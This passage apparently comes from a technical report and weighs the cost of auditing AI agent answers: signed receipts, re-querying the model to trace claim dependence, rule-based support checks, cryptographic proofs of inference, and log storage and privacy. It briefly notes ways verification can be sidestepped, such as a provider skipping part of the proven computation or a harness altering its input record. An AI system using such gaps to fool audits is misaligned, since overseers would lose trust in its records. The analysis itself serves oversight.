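The 12 ms Basu reports is too short to include the model's work. NabaOS adds instructions to every model call and has the model label each claim, which takes extra tokens, although Basu lists the added cost as zero. When an agent's tool calls happen outside the harness, NabaOS has no receipts, so it checks the results independently, for instance by fetching cited pages again. These checks add 200–500 ms.

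Replaying a stored receipt is about 13,000 times faster than rerunning the agent, but it only confirms that the stored record is intact. It doesn't test whether the agent would do the same thing again, as a rerun does.

Judging whether evidence supports a claim can also take little computing time. Hu and colleagues compared a language model with fixed rules that look for conflicting numbers, names, dates and negations. The rules took 0.23 ms per pair and had an F1 score of 0.89, while the model took 0.73 seconds and scored 0.88. The rules still scored 0.87 on kinds of wording they had not been tuned for.

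Souza and colleagues give no overhead figure for recording whole workflows. Their system also logs processor and disk use for every task, and a single print job can have thousands of layers, so the volume of data could matter more there than in a short agent run.

### Why re-querying can be cheap

The slow method in the table makes a model call for each sentence it tries to remove, and most of those calls contain most of the text. BLIP saves money by making its early calls very short: the first contains one of its 20 blocks, the second contains two, and so on. If L blocks are enough, the calls together read

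(1 + 2 + … + L) / 20

of the text's length. For three blocks, that is 6/20, or 30% of one full reading. In about three quarters of cases, three blocks or fewer were enough. For eight blocks it would be 180%, which is why BLIP switches to a different search at about that point.

Pruning leaves between 10% and 20% of the text, so each later call is cheap as well. Caching lowers the cost further, because providers charge less for the beginning of a prompt if the model has recently processed the same words, and removing sentences from the end doesn't change the beginning. The discount was 50% for GPT-4o mini and 75% for Gemini 2 Flash.

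BLIP is efficient only when an answer depends on few sentences. For a total that covers 200 late deliveries, it would have to test removing each row while keeping the other 199, which amounts to reading the whole table 199 times before any discount. Lin and colleagues recommend SQL for questions that need logical operations on the data, and a database can trace this total with one query.

The measured times also exclude ranking the passages, which Lin and colleagues did in advance. An agent fetches pages during its run, so a harness would have to rank them then or afterwards.

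Evergreen saves money mostly by judging fewer rows. Stopping once the result is settled cut costs 9.5-fold on the claims where it applied. Sampling cut costs about threefold, as did combining several questions about a row into one model call. These savings can't be multiplied together because turning off early stopping also turns off sampling. Over all 32 claims with Opus 4.6, Evergreen cut costs 3.1-fold but time by only about a fifth.

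Lee and colleagues report a 7.0-fold saving by comparing Evergreen with Qwen3-VL, at $0.183 per claim, to the most accurate outside method, which used Claude models and cost $1.29. Much of that saving comes from the difference in model prices. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the rows in both systems, Evergreen cost $3.25, more than twice as much as the outside method, though it was also more accurate.

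Turning off sampling for an absence claim such as C3 loses much of the saving, because Evergreen must then judge every row in scope to confirm the claim.

### A budget for twenty claims

Suppose a model reads 50,000 tokens and writes an answer with 20 claims. To find out what each claim depended on, the harness asks the model again 6 times per claim, each time with half the text:

20 × 6 × 25,000 = 3,000,000 tokens

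The tests use 60 times as many input tokens as the original query. At $5 per million input tokens, the rate Lee and colleagues used for Claude Opus 4.6, reading the original text costs $0.25 and the tests cost $15.

BLIP's figure of 1.1 to 1.4 times the original query's compute is for tracing one answer to one question, so it is consistent with the larger total above. In that budget, each claim takes 6 × 25,000 / 50,000 = 3 times the compute of the original query. At 1.3 times per claim, BLIP's better search would reduce the total from 60 to 26 times the original, but the number of claims would still be the largest factor.

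The factor of 60 also assumes that the model read the text only once. An agent usually sends its growing context to the model at every step. If the context grew to 50,000 tokens over 20 equal steps, the run would have read

2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 525,000 tokens

and the tests would cost about 6 times as much as the run, ignoring discounts for cached text. On the other hand, a model's answers vary, so the harness might have to repeat each test. Three repetitions would bring the total to 9 million tokens.

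The easiest way to use fewer tokens is to avoid re-querying the model for claims that a program can trace. If code or a database can trace 15 of the 20 claims, the other five need 750,000 tokens, or 15 times the original query. Switching to a cheaper model is less useful. Evergreen can use one because it only checks whether the data supports a claim, but a test of dependence has to use the model that wrote the answer, since another model may rely on different evidence.

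### Proving that the model ran

A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a given output from a given input. A zero-knowledge proof can also keep the model's weights private. According to Basu, such proofs take minutes per query. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 to 526 seconds for three sizes of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, with only 16 tokens of context. Those tests ran on CPUs instead of a GPU.

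Sable is much faster relative to model size. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Proving 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds, so at that rate the 50,000-token query above would need at least 20 minutes.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs of this kind would leak a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. Sable's proofs also apply to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. On a standard text, this version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. A company would have to run the whole-number version to get proofs of the answers it actually gives.

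Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it processes about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, in batches of 24 texts, for a much larger model. But by default, each proof checks only the one token that follows a 1,024-token text. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary deployment takes to read the same prompt.

Checking only part of the computation takes less work. Song's design proves randomly chosen parts in the background, after the user has the answer. Even so, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

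A proof would make it hard for a harness to delete the news page from its record of the model's input, because the remaining input would usually produce a different answer. The proof would not show which rows C1 depended on. It also would not show that a claim is true, since, as Basu points out, a model can run correctly and still produce a false claim.

### Always or only on demand

A harness should record and sign every run, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a missing observation later, and a signature added after a dispute begins proves little. Simple checks can also run every time. Rule-based support checks take 0.23 ms each, or about 5 ms for 20 claims. A language model would use about 5,900 tokens to check the same claims, and would take nearly 15 seconds if it judged them one after another.

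Re-querying can usually wait until someone questions an answer. If that happens to one answer in a hundred, the 3 million tokens average out to 30,000 per answer, which is 60% of the tokens used by the original query instead of 60 times as many.

Waiting to test claims has two risks. The test requires the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn by then. A company that runs an open-weight model can keep a copy, but one that relies on a commercial service may have to test important claims early. Also, some results are useful only before a decision. If the company plans to drop Borel because of the agent's answer, it should test the claims about Borel first.

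### Storage and privacy

Receipts take little space, even for long answers. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a receipt averaged 1,876 bytes and the log of a run 11,243 bytes, and receipts increased storage by 16.9%. That percentage would be higher for longer answers. Twenty receipts of the same size would take 37,520 bytes, more than three times as much as the log.

The source text takes more storage. A context of 50,000 tokens is roughly 200 kilobytes of English, so a company that produces 1,000 answers a day, each from a context that size, would store about 73 gigabytes a year. Keeping one copy of each version of a page or table, with links from every run that used it, would reduce this. Sable's proofs are far larger, at 134.8 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens, so 1,000 proofs a day would take about 140 gigabytes daily.

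For most companies, the greater drawback of keeping source data is probably the risk to privacy. A log of an agent's observations can contain copies of emails, medical records or customer complaints, often under different access rules from the originals. Even a short receipt can reveal private details, such as the sender and subject of an email in Basu's example.

Replacing the data with hashes does not always hide it. Someone who knows the format of the delivery table could hash "Acme, 0 days late", "Acme, 1 day late" and so on until one matches the hash of d1. Adding a secret random value to each row before hashing prevents this guessing. Hu and colleagues warn that hashes can also link records, because the same source produces the same hash wherever it appears.

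They recommend storing only the passage that an audit needs, restricting access to the full logs, and setting a date for deleting confidential documents. This protects people's data but limits what anyone can check later. A stored passage may be enough to show that Acme delivered late, but an auditor would need more to rerun the model on the original context, confirm that no Turin delivery was late, or find a gate-log entry that contradicts the claim. Once the company deletes the source, an auditor can still use the hash to verify a copy that someone else kept, but without such a copy nobody can check the claim against the data.
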